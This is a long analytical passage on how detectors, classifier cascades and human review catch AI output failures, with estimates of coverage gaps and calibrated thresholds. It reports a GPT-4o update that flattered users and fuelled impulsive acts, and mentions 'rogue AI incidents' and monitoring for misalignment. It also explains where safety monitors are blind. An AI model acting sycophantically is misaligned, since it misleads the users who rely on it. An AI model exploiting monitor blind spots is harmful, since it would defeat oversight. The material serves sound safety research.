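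### A trained error predictor for content moderation

Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, tested whether combining several signals reduces escalations. Their system asks a language model whether a piece of content falls into a category such as violence. The model must answer with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the policy's definition doesn't settle the case.

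The system then computes three groups of features. The first describes how the model spread its probability over possible answers, and includes the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy of the top five. The second is the model's stated confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high". The third is whether the model chose 2 or 3. These two answers also help with routing, because a case with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer and a gap in the policy can go to the people who write it. The team tried asking the model to reason step by step, but this inflated its confidence, so they left those features out of the results.

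A ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, combines the features into a probability that the language model is right. It learns from examples people have labelled. If the probability is too low, the system escalates the case.

The text dataset contains 1,680 English passages labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers treated each passage-label pair as a separate case. The video dataset contains 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The researchers removed some correct decisions and fixed the number of errors in each test set at 150 among roughly 900 text cases and 45 among roughly 300 video cases. Escalation rates on live traffic, where errors may be rarer, could therefore be quite different.

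The predictor worked better on text than on video. On text, it escalated 148 of gpt-4o-mini's cases (16%), while the simplest baseline, which used only the gap between the top two probabilities, escalated 331 (37%). The predictor also separated right from wrong decisions better than any single signal for all seven models tested on text, but for only three of the nine tested on video. With gpt-4o-mini, video escalations fell from 107 to 80.

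### Recalculating the cost saving

Bachar and colleagues also report that the predictor cut gpt-4o-mini's cost on the text data from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for trusting every decision. They based the cost of a review on reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of a missed error on the estimated business lost when customers leave. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of a missed error, so by the threshold rule, a review saves money only if the decision has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

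Savings of 70% would be surprising under such a strict condition. The published formula explains them. With M for the cost of a missed error and R for the cost of a review, it is:

cost = M × missed errors + (R − M) × caught errors + R × correct decisions escalated

Catching an error already removes it from the first term, which saves M. The second term subtracts M again, so the formula appears to count the saving from each caught error twice. Subtracting M would make sense in a formula for the change in cost compared with trusting everything, but that formula would have no first term and would give $0, instead of $127, for trusting everything.

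Bachar and colleagues don't report how many errors each method caught, so the calculation below estimates the counts from their rounded figures.

- Trusting all 150 errors costs $127, so M = 127 / 150 = $0.847.
- A review costs R = 0.64 × 0.847 = $0.542, so 148 reviews cost $80.20.
- If the predictor catches k errors, the published formula gives 0.847 × (150 − k) + 80.20 − 0.847 × k. Setting this equal to $38 gives k ≈ 100.
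- Ordinary accounting charges for the 50 missed errors and the 148 reviews: 42.33 + 80.20 = $122.53.

The saving over trusting every decision is therefore about $4.50, or 4%. Rounding in the published table could move the total by about a dollar either way. The same method gives the other rows:

| Method, gpt-4o-mini on text | Escalated | Errors caught (estimated) | Published cost | Ordinary cost (estimated) |
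|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | $127 |
| Highest probability | 339 | 102 | $138 | $224 |
| Gap between top two | 331 | 103 | $132 | $219 |
| Trained predictor | 148 | 100 | $38 | $123 |

For the other six models tested on text, the trained predictor's ordinary cost is between $128 and $164, so trusting every decision would have cost about the same or less. The paper has a second table for different cost ratios, but it can't serve as a check because its costs for gpt-4o-mini go from 78 to 38 to 178 as reviews become more expensive, while costs under the formula can only rise.

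After the recalculation, the predictor still targets errors better than the highest-probability baseline. It caught about as many errors while escalating fewer than half as many decisions. About two-thirds of the decisions it escalated were wrong, compared with less than a third for the baseline.

Better targeting would save much more money if errors were more expensive. If a missed error cost as much as 10 reviews, trusting everything would cost the equivalent of 1,500 reviews, the cheapest baseline 801, and the trained predictor 648. An operator facing those costs would also lower the threshold for escalation, which might improve all the methods.

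### Pinocchio and three-tier routing

The moderation predictor needs token probabilities, which many providers hide. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that needs only the question and the answer. It reads both once and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter open model on 32,419 graded answers to 20 sets of test questions. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Strong models rarely fail easy tests, so the team favoured tests on which those models scored between 20% and 80%, and included questions about images, where errors are more common.

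On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 86% of the time. The best baseline that also needed only a single pass scored 65%. On thirteen models whose answers were not in the training data, Pinocchio averaged 81%. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well as the full one, so the detector can run with little compute.

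Some of this accuracy comes from recognising hard questions. When Hayes and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, Pinocchio ranked the right one first 73% of the time. In the main test, it also received the names of the question set and the model that wrote the answer. Removing these names lowered its score from 86% to 81%, which is probably closer to what an operator would see, since customers' questions don't belong to a named test.

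The team then simulated a financial analysis service with three tiers. The system releases answers that Pinocchio rates as reliable, sends middling ones to a junior analyst and sends the rest to a senior analyst. Of 1,930 answers, 571 went into the reliable tier, and 27 of those (4.7%) were wrong.

That error rate is probably too low. The questions came from nine general tests of science, mathematics and factual knowledge, and none came from a financial service. The held-out test data contain only about 900 answers from those nine tests, so more than half of the 1,930 answers came from elsewhere, possibly from Pinocchio's own training data. In a separate simulation on held-out answers from three models, the top tier contained 34% to 43% of answers, and 10% to 12% of those were wrong.

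The simulation's savings also depend on the costs Hayes and colleagues assumed, which were $50 for a senior review, $20 for a junior one and $0.50 for an automated answer. At those rates, they calculated that three-tier routing would reduce the total from $96,500 to $60,244. They did not measure any analyst's performance, and the total excludes any cost from the 27 wrong answers. Releasing 571 answers instead of sending them to a senior analyst saves 571 × $49.50, or about $28,300. If each wrong answer cost more than about $1,050, the errors would cost more than that saving.

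In a second simulation, on 1,006 answers to medical and scientific questions, raising the required probability of being correct from 0.8 to 0.9 cut the acceptance rate from 34% to 27% and the number of wrong answers released from 26 to about 11. The stricter threshold thus required about 70 extra reviews to prevent about 15 errors, which is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies about five reviews. These answers may also overlap with the training data.

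The team also measured how many of the held-out answers people would have to review to make 95% of all answers correct. In Pinocchio's order, which starts with the most doubtful answers, they would have to review 78% or 79%, depending on the model. The paper compares this with 100% for random order and reports a reduction of 21% or 22%.

Random order should do better than that if reviewers correct every error they read. About 52% of the held-out answers were already right, so a team reading at random would expect to reach 95% correct after reading about 90% of the answers. By that comparison, Pinocchio saves about 11 percentage points of review. So many answers were wrong that even a perfect detector would have to send 43% of them to people, so the result is a poor guide to savings in a system with few failures, like the running example.

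### When an extra tier adds nothing

An extra automated tier between the first detector and the reviewers can correct decisions or clear false alarms before they reach people. It is worth having if these benefits outweigh its running costs and the harm from any new mistakes it makes.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) report such a case in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*. Researchers who write systematic reviews first screen thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers to read in full. The study gave this task to GPT-5.4-mini, using records from eight reviews of drugs. If the model stated low or medium confidence, or used words such as "borderline" or "unclear", the system was meant to show it a separate classifier's verdict and ask it to reconsider.

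On average, 22.2% of records qualified for a second pass, ranging from 6.5% to 32.7% across the eight reviews. The model did not change any decisions. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha conclude that current models cannot resolve their own doubtful cases this way, and recommend sending those cases to a person instead.

The second pass may also have changed no decisions because the software returned the stored first answer instead of querying the model again. The software stored each response under the record, the experimental condition, the classifier's verdict and the model, but apparently not the pass. The two-pass system used an average of 323 tokens per record and the single pass used 324, although a fifth of the records should have needed a second, longer prompt. The two systems' results also differed slightly, with an average recall of 0.90 for two passes and 0.91 for one, which shouldn't happen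 if both started from the same decisions and none changed. The study shows that operators should count how many decisions an extra tier changes, but it is weak evidence that a second pass can never help.

The opposite problem is a first tier that discards too much. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a cascade on 2,364 web pages, with a small model choosing which pages a stronger model would check for overlays (elements that cover part of the page). Halving the stronger model's workload made the cascade miss roughly a third of the real overlays. The stronger model never checks the pages the small model drops, so the cascade's recall can't be higher than the small model's. The paper recommends running the stronger model on every page and using the cascade only when traffic is too heavy for that.

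### Classifier cascades in production

An automated cascade with two tiers has a simple average cost per output:

cost = cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the strong check

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a cascade of classifiers that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so escalating less would have saved little.

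The production version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe that reads activations Claude has already computed, so the first tier needs almost no extra computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges, which brings the total to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier total. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar reduction. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's first generation of classifiers.

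For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. The team ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which tests a system alongside the live one. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate 55,000 and the full system would refuse about 500. The second tier therefore clears about 99% of the first tier's flags, and if people otherwise had to read them, this would spare them most of that work. The second tier also adds information, since the probe's scores were less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other.

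Anthropic had people try to get past the system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This measures resistance to deliberate attacks, not the share of harmful exchanges the system misses in ordinary traffic. The cascade also ends in an automatic refusal instead of a human review, so its low cost doesn't include reviewers.

According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described similar designs for screening production traffic. The common pattern is to run a check that uses little compute on everything, then a stronger check on whatever the first one flags. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by its deployed Astra models for signs of misalignment, and acknowledges that this requires significant computing power.

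*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses to moderate videos. The first tier compares each new video with a bank of known high-risk examples and filters out 97.5% of traffic. A large model that can process both video and text examines the rest. The cascade uses 1.5% of the computation that the large model would need to check everything. In live tests on 12 types of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and its precision, the share of those actions that were correct, rose by 19%.

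These figures don't measure how many violations the first tier misses. Wang and colleagues tested the large model on 50,000 videos that the first tier had already selected, so the results exclude any violations that tier had dropped. They acknowledge that the system may miss some violations because of this tier, but they don't estimate how many.

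## Failures of kinds the detector was never built to find

The first tier of TikTok's cascade will probably pass a video that breaks the rules in a way unlike anything in its bank of examples, however accurately it compares them. Any detector that learns from past failures has the same limitation. How much this matters depends on what share of the failures in live traffic are of kinds the detector can recognise.

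### Detector coverage and the recall formula

Let c be detector coverage, the share of failures that belong to kinds the detector flags more often than good outputs. Let r be the share of covered failures that the detector flags, and f the share of good outputs that it flags, which is its background flag rate. Then:

true recall = c × r + (1 − c) × f

The second term is there because a detector that raises false alarms also catches some uncovered failures by accident. In the running example, c is 0.8, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so true recall is 0.72 + 0.02, or 74%.

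A test set of labelled failures measures only r, because it contains no examples of the kinds nobody has labelled. A team that reports r as its overall recall therefore overstates that recall by (1 − c) × (r − f), which is the gap between 90% and 74% in the example. Even if the detector caught every failure of the covered kinds, recall would be only 82%. Reaching 90% at the same background rate would require both perfect detection of covered kinds and coverage of at least 89%.

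Lowering the threshold catches more unforeseen failures, but only by flagging more of everything. To catch half of the 400 unforeseen failures a day this way, the detector would also have to flag half of the good outputs, about 49,000.

The formula slightly overstates the detector's performance, because the detector flags uncovered kinds of failure at or below the background rate. It flags some kinds, such as confident answers to vague questions, well below that rate. Coverage also depends on more than labels. A detector may cover an unlabelled kind of failure because it resembles a labelled one, and it may fail to cover a familiar kind of mistake that the model makes with high confidence.

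Even when a test set includes a kind of failure, recall alone doesn't show whether the detector covers it. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guardrails, which are classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The team collected safety rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, then had language models write texts that break each rule and similar texts that don't. Here are three of the results for finance:

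| Guardrail | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86% | 4% |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 83% | 74% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 45% | 46% |

The last column is calculated from each guardrail's recall and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, which was roughly the design. LlamaGuard 2 has nearly the same recall as Granite Guardian, but mostly because it flags almost everything. The small LlamaGuard 3 model flags safe and unsafe texts at about the same rate, so it doesn't cover finance at all, despite its 45% recall. Three other guardrails flagged none of the unsafe finance texts.

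Good coverage in one domain doesn't guarantee it in another. Granite Guardian's recall fell to 74% in law and 55% in code generation.

### Why the gap can persist

There is a simple argument that a flagging pipeline will not find its own blind spots:

1. The detector learns what failures look like from examples that people have labelled.
2. Some failures share no feature with those examples that the detector could use.
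3. The detector therefore flags these failures no more often than it flags good outputs.
4. People read only what the detector flags.
5. New labels come only from what people read.

If all of this is true, each new version of the detector learns from nearly the same kinds of failure as the last one. In the running example, a day of review produces labels for 1,440 failures of known kinds and 40 of unforeseen kinds. Unforeseen kinds make up 20% of all failures but only 2.7% of the new labels. A team that tested its detector on those labels would also overestimate the detector's performance, because the detector had already flagged every failure in them.

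The gap may close over time, since 40 of the 400 unforeseen failures each day reach a reviewer. If a single kind accounts for half of the 400, reviewers will see about 20 examples of it a day and will probably notice the pattern within a week. A kind that occurs once a day will reach them about once every ten days, and each case may look like an isolated slip. Under the example's assumptions, reviewers looking for unforeseen kinds would do almost as well searching flagged outputs as a random sample, because these failures make up 0.35% of flagged outputs and 0.40% of all outputs.

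Improving the pipeline can make this worse. If the team cut the background flag rate from 10% to 1%, reviewers would avoid most of the false alarms but see only 4 unforeseen failures a day. A second automated tier has a similar effect because it can't tell unforeseen failures from false alarms. The second classifier in Anthropic's cascade clears about 99% of the first tier's flags. If a second tier in the running example cleared unforeseen failures at that rate, one would reach a person every two or three days. The example also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure, even those that match none of their listed error codes.

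The weakest premise is that new labels come only from flagged outputs, because labels can also come from user complaints and from employees who notice problems while using the product. But users can complain about a wrong output only if they can tell it was wrong. The man with the swollen calf had no way of knowing that the reply should have mentioned the swelling.

The first premise also applies only partly to ambiguity detectors. Semantic entropy, for example, needs no labelled failures, although a team will normally use some to set the threshold. It relies on failures coming with varied answers, so it covers the kinds of failure that do.

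### Wu's audit of a production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) compares the checks on a working personal assistant system with the failures they missed. The system has run continuously since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some using language models, and sends its owner digests and alerts through messaging apps. By June it had 4,286 unit tests, which test individual pieces of code, and 827 other checks. Between April 9 and June 2, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and people noticed most of them before any check detected them.

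In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. Because of a logging mistake, the system stored the error messages where it normally kept signals drawn from the owner's notes. A language model then looked for themes in this material and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models), which the system sent to the owner as a routine digest. The text was fluent and consistent with the model's input, so an ambiguity detector would probably have released it too.

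Wu audited the first 15 incidents, asking whether the checks in place at the time could have caught each one, why they hadn't, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop a repeat.

| Finding | Incidents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have fully prevented it | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given partial warning | 2 |
| The checks missed it because none had considered that aspect of the system | 12 |
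| Checks added afterwards scored at least "half" on blocking a repeat | 13 |

Wu concludes that audits are good at stopping repeats and poor at predicting new failures.

The zero is less impressive because Wu included only incidents that had left every indicator green, which excluded anything the existing checks had fully prevented. The 12 is more informative because it helps explain the misses, most of which were outside everything the checks measured. Wu also found a simpler failure, in which 67 checks had been running empty code for months and reporting success each time. The operators now test each new check by deliberately causing the fault it should catch.

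The figure of 13 is based on a judgement about whether the new checks would work, not on a count of repeats they had stopped. Whether a mistake recurred depended largely on how general the fix was. The operators repaired one missing import statement, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight other scripts. When they turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, Wu recorded no repeats.

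The evidence comes from one system over eight weeks, and the system's own operators, Wu and Claude, judged it. Claude also helped write the code, the incident reports and the paper. The study could not include failures that were still hidden when it ended. Only 4 of the 22 incidents involved fabricated content, and most of the rest were ordinary software faults. The checks were mostly handwritten rules, so the result applies to trained detectors only by analogy.

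The study does support the claim that gaps persist. Wu reports that as the operators added checks, silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each in a new form. There were fewer incidents in the last five weeks, after the operators had also started removing redundant parts of the system, but Wu warns that there may be other explanations.

### Failures that no available signal could show

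A new check helps only if something it can measure differs between the failures and the good outputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses this condition to distinguish two kinds of blindness. Blindness is "incidental" if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody has deployed a monitor that uses them. For example, a chatbot's leaks of personal data may go unnoticed because nobody set up a simple pattern search on its outputs. Blindness is "structural" if no function of the available signals could tell the failing state from a healthy one.

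Bajaj's example of a structural failure is a bug in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. In one correction step, the code averaged a ratio over the whole sequence instead of calculating it for each token. The training loss fell normally even though the updates to the model were wrong. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with the specification for another model, DeepSeek-V3. Bajaj counts this as structural because no measurement taken during training could have exposed it. But a test against a correct reference implementation might have caught it before release, so the classification depends on which signals count as available.

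The reply to the man with the swollen calf could be an example of structural or incidental blindness, depending on what the detector reads. If it reads only the draft, the blindness is structural, because the same words would be a good answer to a patient with a healthy calf. If it also reads his message, the blindness is incidental, because the necessary information is there. If he hadn't mentioned his calf, nothing in the exchange would show that he needed urgent care.

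An operator can fix incidental blindness by adding a new monitor, which raises c. Structural blindness keeps detection at the background rate, because the detector receives the same signals from the failures as from good outputs and can't distinguish them. More training data or a larger detector won't change that. The pipeline needs new information, such as an extra question to the patient or a phone call two days later.

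Bajaj judges most deployment failures in three of the paper's six categories to be incidental, which is encouraging. The paper also reports that monitoring and evaluation failed to flag 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents. Those incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, so the figure isn't an estimate for AI systems in general. Bajaj also counts one category, failures in the evaluation itself, as silent by definition.

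### Updates that passed their developers' tests

Developers have described several failures that their own tests didn't measure. Those tests examined whole models or products, while a flagging pipeline examines individual outputs, but both depend on someone deciding what to measure.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

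OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's guidelines for its models discouraged it. But none of the launch evaluations measured it, and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. In Bajaj's terms, this blindness was incidental, and OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests after the rollback. The trial with users may have been misleading, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers and a more sycophantic model could therefore score better. A detector built on user approval might flag flattering outputs less often than good ones.

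A 2026 case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It knew from its tests that this would make the model slightly less capable, but users disliked the trade-off.
- On March 26, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful.
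- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep responses short, which made the assistant worse at coding.

Anthropic's evaluations and internal use did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests, and several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction about length. The team later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop that the original tests had missed. Anthropic says users made the fixes possible by reporting problems and posting reproducible examples.

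Some failures are visible only across many outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. No evaluation score fell, but users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. During the investigation, a safety researcher asked the team to check for the two words, and they found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before GPT-5.1 came out. OpenAI traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

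The harm was minor. A detector that reads one output at a time would have had little to flag, because a single goblin metaphor is acceptable. A monitor that compared word frequencies from month to month could have shown the change.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. This delay doesn't establish that a detector missed them. Nor do any of these cases show how common failures outside a detector's coverage are, because developers can only write about the ones they eventually found.

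### Harm topics withheld from training

Detectors may still recognise many failures that nobody labelled. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested this on a small classifier that screens users' requests. Each unsafe request in their dataset belongs to one of 16 topics. They compared a version of the classifier trained on the full dataset with one trained without any examples from four randomly chosen topics.

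| Topic | F1, trained on all topics | F1, topic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three of the four topics were almost unaffected. The paper's text calls the 62.2 for copyright "accuracy", but its table reports F1. If each topic's test contained only unsafe requests, recall on copyright fell from about 77% to 45%. Even 45% is probably far above the rate at which the classifier flags harmless requests, so all four withheld topics would count as covered. This is good evidence against assuming that a detector always misses kinds of failure that are new to it.

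However, the withheld topics were not very new. The training data included a topic for misinformation that causes material harm, which is very close to disinformation. Violence and fraud also have a lot in common with other harmful requests. Copyright requests often look innocent, which may be why detection transferred worst to them. All 16 topics came from a list that people had already written. The failures in the developers' accounts have much less in common with any of these topics. Training on harmful requests gives a classifier little basis for detecting flattery or a missing warning about a calf.

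### Unfamiliar sources and formats

Detectors can also lose much of their accuracy when the harms are familiar but the text comes from a dataset they were not trained on. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined examples from nine safety datasets under one list of 15 harm categories. They trained guardrails on seven of the datasets and tested them on the other two.

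| Guardrail | F1, familiar sources | F1, withheld sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, withheld sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91 | 37 | 89% | 81% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90 | 66 | 88% | 85% |

Accuracy hides most of the decline because most examples in the withheld datasets were safe. Both guardrails were tested on the same examples, so their scores together limit how many could have been unsafe. Given those limits, Qwen3Guard's recall must have been between about 23% and 37% on the withheld datasets, compared with at least 84% on familiar ones.

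A change of format can reduce detection even more. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller Qwen3Guard model. Its F1 was between 75 and 85 on four sets of ordinary prompts, but only 10 on records of what AI agents did during long tasks. A guardrail built for agent records scored 71, so the task was feasible.

The smaller Qwen3Guard's confidence was also misleading. On the agent records, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 49 percentage points. Every public guardrail in the study had an average gap of more than 30 points on at least one unfamiliar format. A pipeline that sends only low-confidence cases to people will therefore let through many of the errors a guardrail makes on unfamiliar material.

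Pham and colleagues found a fairly easy remedy. They rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, replies, conversations, records of single agents and records of several agents working together. Training the small model on these raised its F1 on the agent benchmark from 10 to 66, with almost no loss on ordinary prompts and replies. The training data included synthetic agent records, so the team had anticipated the general format if not its details. They don't claim the method works for entirely new safety domains.

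Mo and colleagues' system sends each conversation to one or more specialist guardrails, and a developer can add a specialist for a new threat without retraining the others. This shortens the time between discovering a new kind of failure and covering it, but someone still has to discover it and label examples.

### Open-ended AI judges

A team could give a strong general model the request, the output and any relevant records and ask it whether anything is wrong, instead of relying on a fixed list of failures. The model might well flag the swollen calf without needing a label called "missed escalation of care", because it has learned about blood clots from medical texts.

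Some evidence suggests that this helps. On the agent records, GPT-5.2 scored 67 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62 in Pham and colleagues' tests, far above the small guardrail's 10, and newer models would probably do better. But deciding whether a record is safe is a narrower task than finding any possible fault. Anthropic came closer to testing the broader task when it ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the Claude Code problems. With access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug that kept clearing old reasoning, while Opus 4.6 did not. However, the engineers already knew that these changes were faulty, and Anthropic does not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

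Wu added a daily AI "observer" that criticised the previous day's outputs. It found real problems, including a fabrication. But it also looked for files in the wrong place and, because of a fault in how it sampled text, reported a truncation that hadn't happened. An AI judge can also fail, and its failures may be as hard to foresee as those of the system it checks.

Suppose a judge raised detection of unforeseen failures in the running example from 10% to 50%. True recall would rise from 74% to 82% (0.72 + 0.2 × 0.5), the same gain the team would get from perfect detection of known kinds. If the judge also flagged another 5% of good outputs, reviewers would read about 5,060 more outputs a day to catch 160 more failures, or about 32 more outputs per additional failure caught. Given how serious a missed medical error can be, a hospital would probably accept the extra reading.

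The 50% is an assumption, and an ordinary test set can't provide the real figure because a team can test a judge only on failures that somebody has already identified. The results may not carry over to failures nobody has thought of. A better judge also won't help if the patient never mentions his calf, because the judge has only the information it is given.

### When unusual inputs can be detected

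Novelty detection flags unusual inputs, so it needs no examples of failure. How well it can work depends on how unusual the inputs that cause failures are.

Let P be the distribution of inputs that lead to good outputs, and Q the distribution of inputs that lead to one new kind of failure. A detector flags every input in some region A, so its background flag rate f is P(A), and the share of the new failures that it catches is Q(A). Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one region, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It follows directly that:

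Q(A) ≤ f + d

If the two distributions don't overlap, d is 1 and a detector could in principle catch every failure. A clinic's messages in Morse code would come close to this. If the distributions are identical, d is 0 and no detector can beat its background rate. For messages from patients who mention a second symptom in passing, d may be much closer to 0, because the model answers many of them well. With d at 0.05 and f at 0.10, no detector of unusual inputs could catch more than 15% of the failures.

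The inequality holds for anything a detector can read, including the draft reply and the model's activations. Structural blindness, in Bajaj's sense, is the case where d is 0 for all the available signals taken together.

A large d isn't enough, because the detector also has to flag the right inputs. The best rule flags inputs that are much more common under Q than under P, but nobody knows Q for an unforeseen failure. A typical novelty detector therefore flags whatever is rare under P.

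Suppose that 90% of well-answered messages ask one question in English, 8% ask several questions in English, and 2% are in another language. A new fault makes the model answer only the first question in English messages that ask several. A novelty detector that can flag 2% of ordinary traffic would flag the rarest group, the messages in another language, and catch none of these failures. If it had been built to flag English messages with several questions instead, it could have caught a quarter of the failures with the same number of flags.

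No novelty detector can cover every possible kind of failure unless it flags everything, because some kind of failure could occur only among the inputs it leaves unflagged. Its designers therefore have to guess which sorts of unfamiliarity are dangerous. The detector will also send reviewers many unusual inputs that the model handled well.

New formats are one of the easier cases. An agent's activity log looks so different from a chat message that even a crude novelty check could separate the two. The guardrails in Pham and colleagues' tests were least reliable on this kind of material. A company that adds agents to its chatbot service could have people review every agent log at first, and release some unread only after reviewers had labelled enough to retrain and test the detector.

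## What a flagging pipeline can guarantee

Human labels can do more than train a detector. If people label a random sample of outputs, an operator can use the sample to limit how often accepted outputs fail, even in ways that nobody foresaw, as long as the labellers recognise the failures. The guarantee has this form:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate among accepted outputs is at most α.

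The operator chooses both the limit α and the probability δ. The probability describes the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, up to one calibration in ten will produce a threshold that breaks the 5% limit, and the operator won't know which.

This guarantee applies only to accepted outputs and does not guarantee a minimum recall. In the running example, where 2% of all outputs are failures, an operator could meet a 5% target by releasing every output without review. A target is informative only if it is well below the failure rate without a detector.

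### Setting the threshold

Jung and colleagues developed their version for language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A failure is a verdict that differs from the human label. The method needs a calibration set, a random sample of cases that people have labelled. For any confidence threshold, the operator counts the cases the judge would accept (n) and how many of those verdicts differ from the human label (k).

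The observed rate, k/n, may be low by luck. If the true disagreement rate is R, then k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The method therefore uses an upper bound:

upper bound = largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

If the true rate is above this bound, the chance of drawing a sample with so few disagreements was less than δ.

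Suppose the judge accepts 500 calibration cases and disagrees with the label on 10, an observed rate of 2%, and the operator wants 90% confidence. If the true rate were 3.1%, we would expect about 15 disagreements, and a sample would have 10 or fewer about one time in ten. The upper bound is therefore about 3.1%. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) express this bound as BetaInv(1 − δ; k + 1, n − k), which a spreadsheet can calculate.

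To choose a threshold, the operator tests candidates in an order fixed in advance, from the strictest to the loosest, and stops when a bound exceeds α. The last threshold that passed is the one to use. Here is an invented calibration set of 1,000 cases, with α = 5% and δ = 10%:

| Confidence needed | Accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
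| 0.90 | 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.85 | 650 | 22 | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 36 | 4.8% | 6.0% |

The operator should choose 0.85. At 0.80, the observed rate is still under 5%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 6%.

Testing several thresholds creates several chances to accept a bad one by luck, but the fixed order keeps the total risk at δ. The operator can end up with a threshold whose true rate is above 5% only if the strictest such threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. An operator who tried 1,000 thresholds and kept whichever accepted the most would need a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by 1,000, which raises the bound for 10 disagreements in 500 from 3.1% to about 5.5%.

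For a cascade of judges, Jung and colleagues calibrate the cheapest judge first, then calibrate each later judge on the cases that the earlier ones left undecided. Each of the m judges is allowed a δ/m chance of exceeding the limit on its disagreement rate, so the chance that any of them exceeds it is at most δ. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it stays within the limit if all of theirs do. The proof treats the earlier thresholds as fixed, although the same labels helped to choose them. Using fresh labels for each judge would close that gap.

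### The summary-judging experiment

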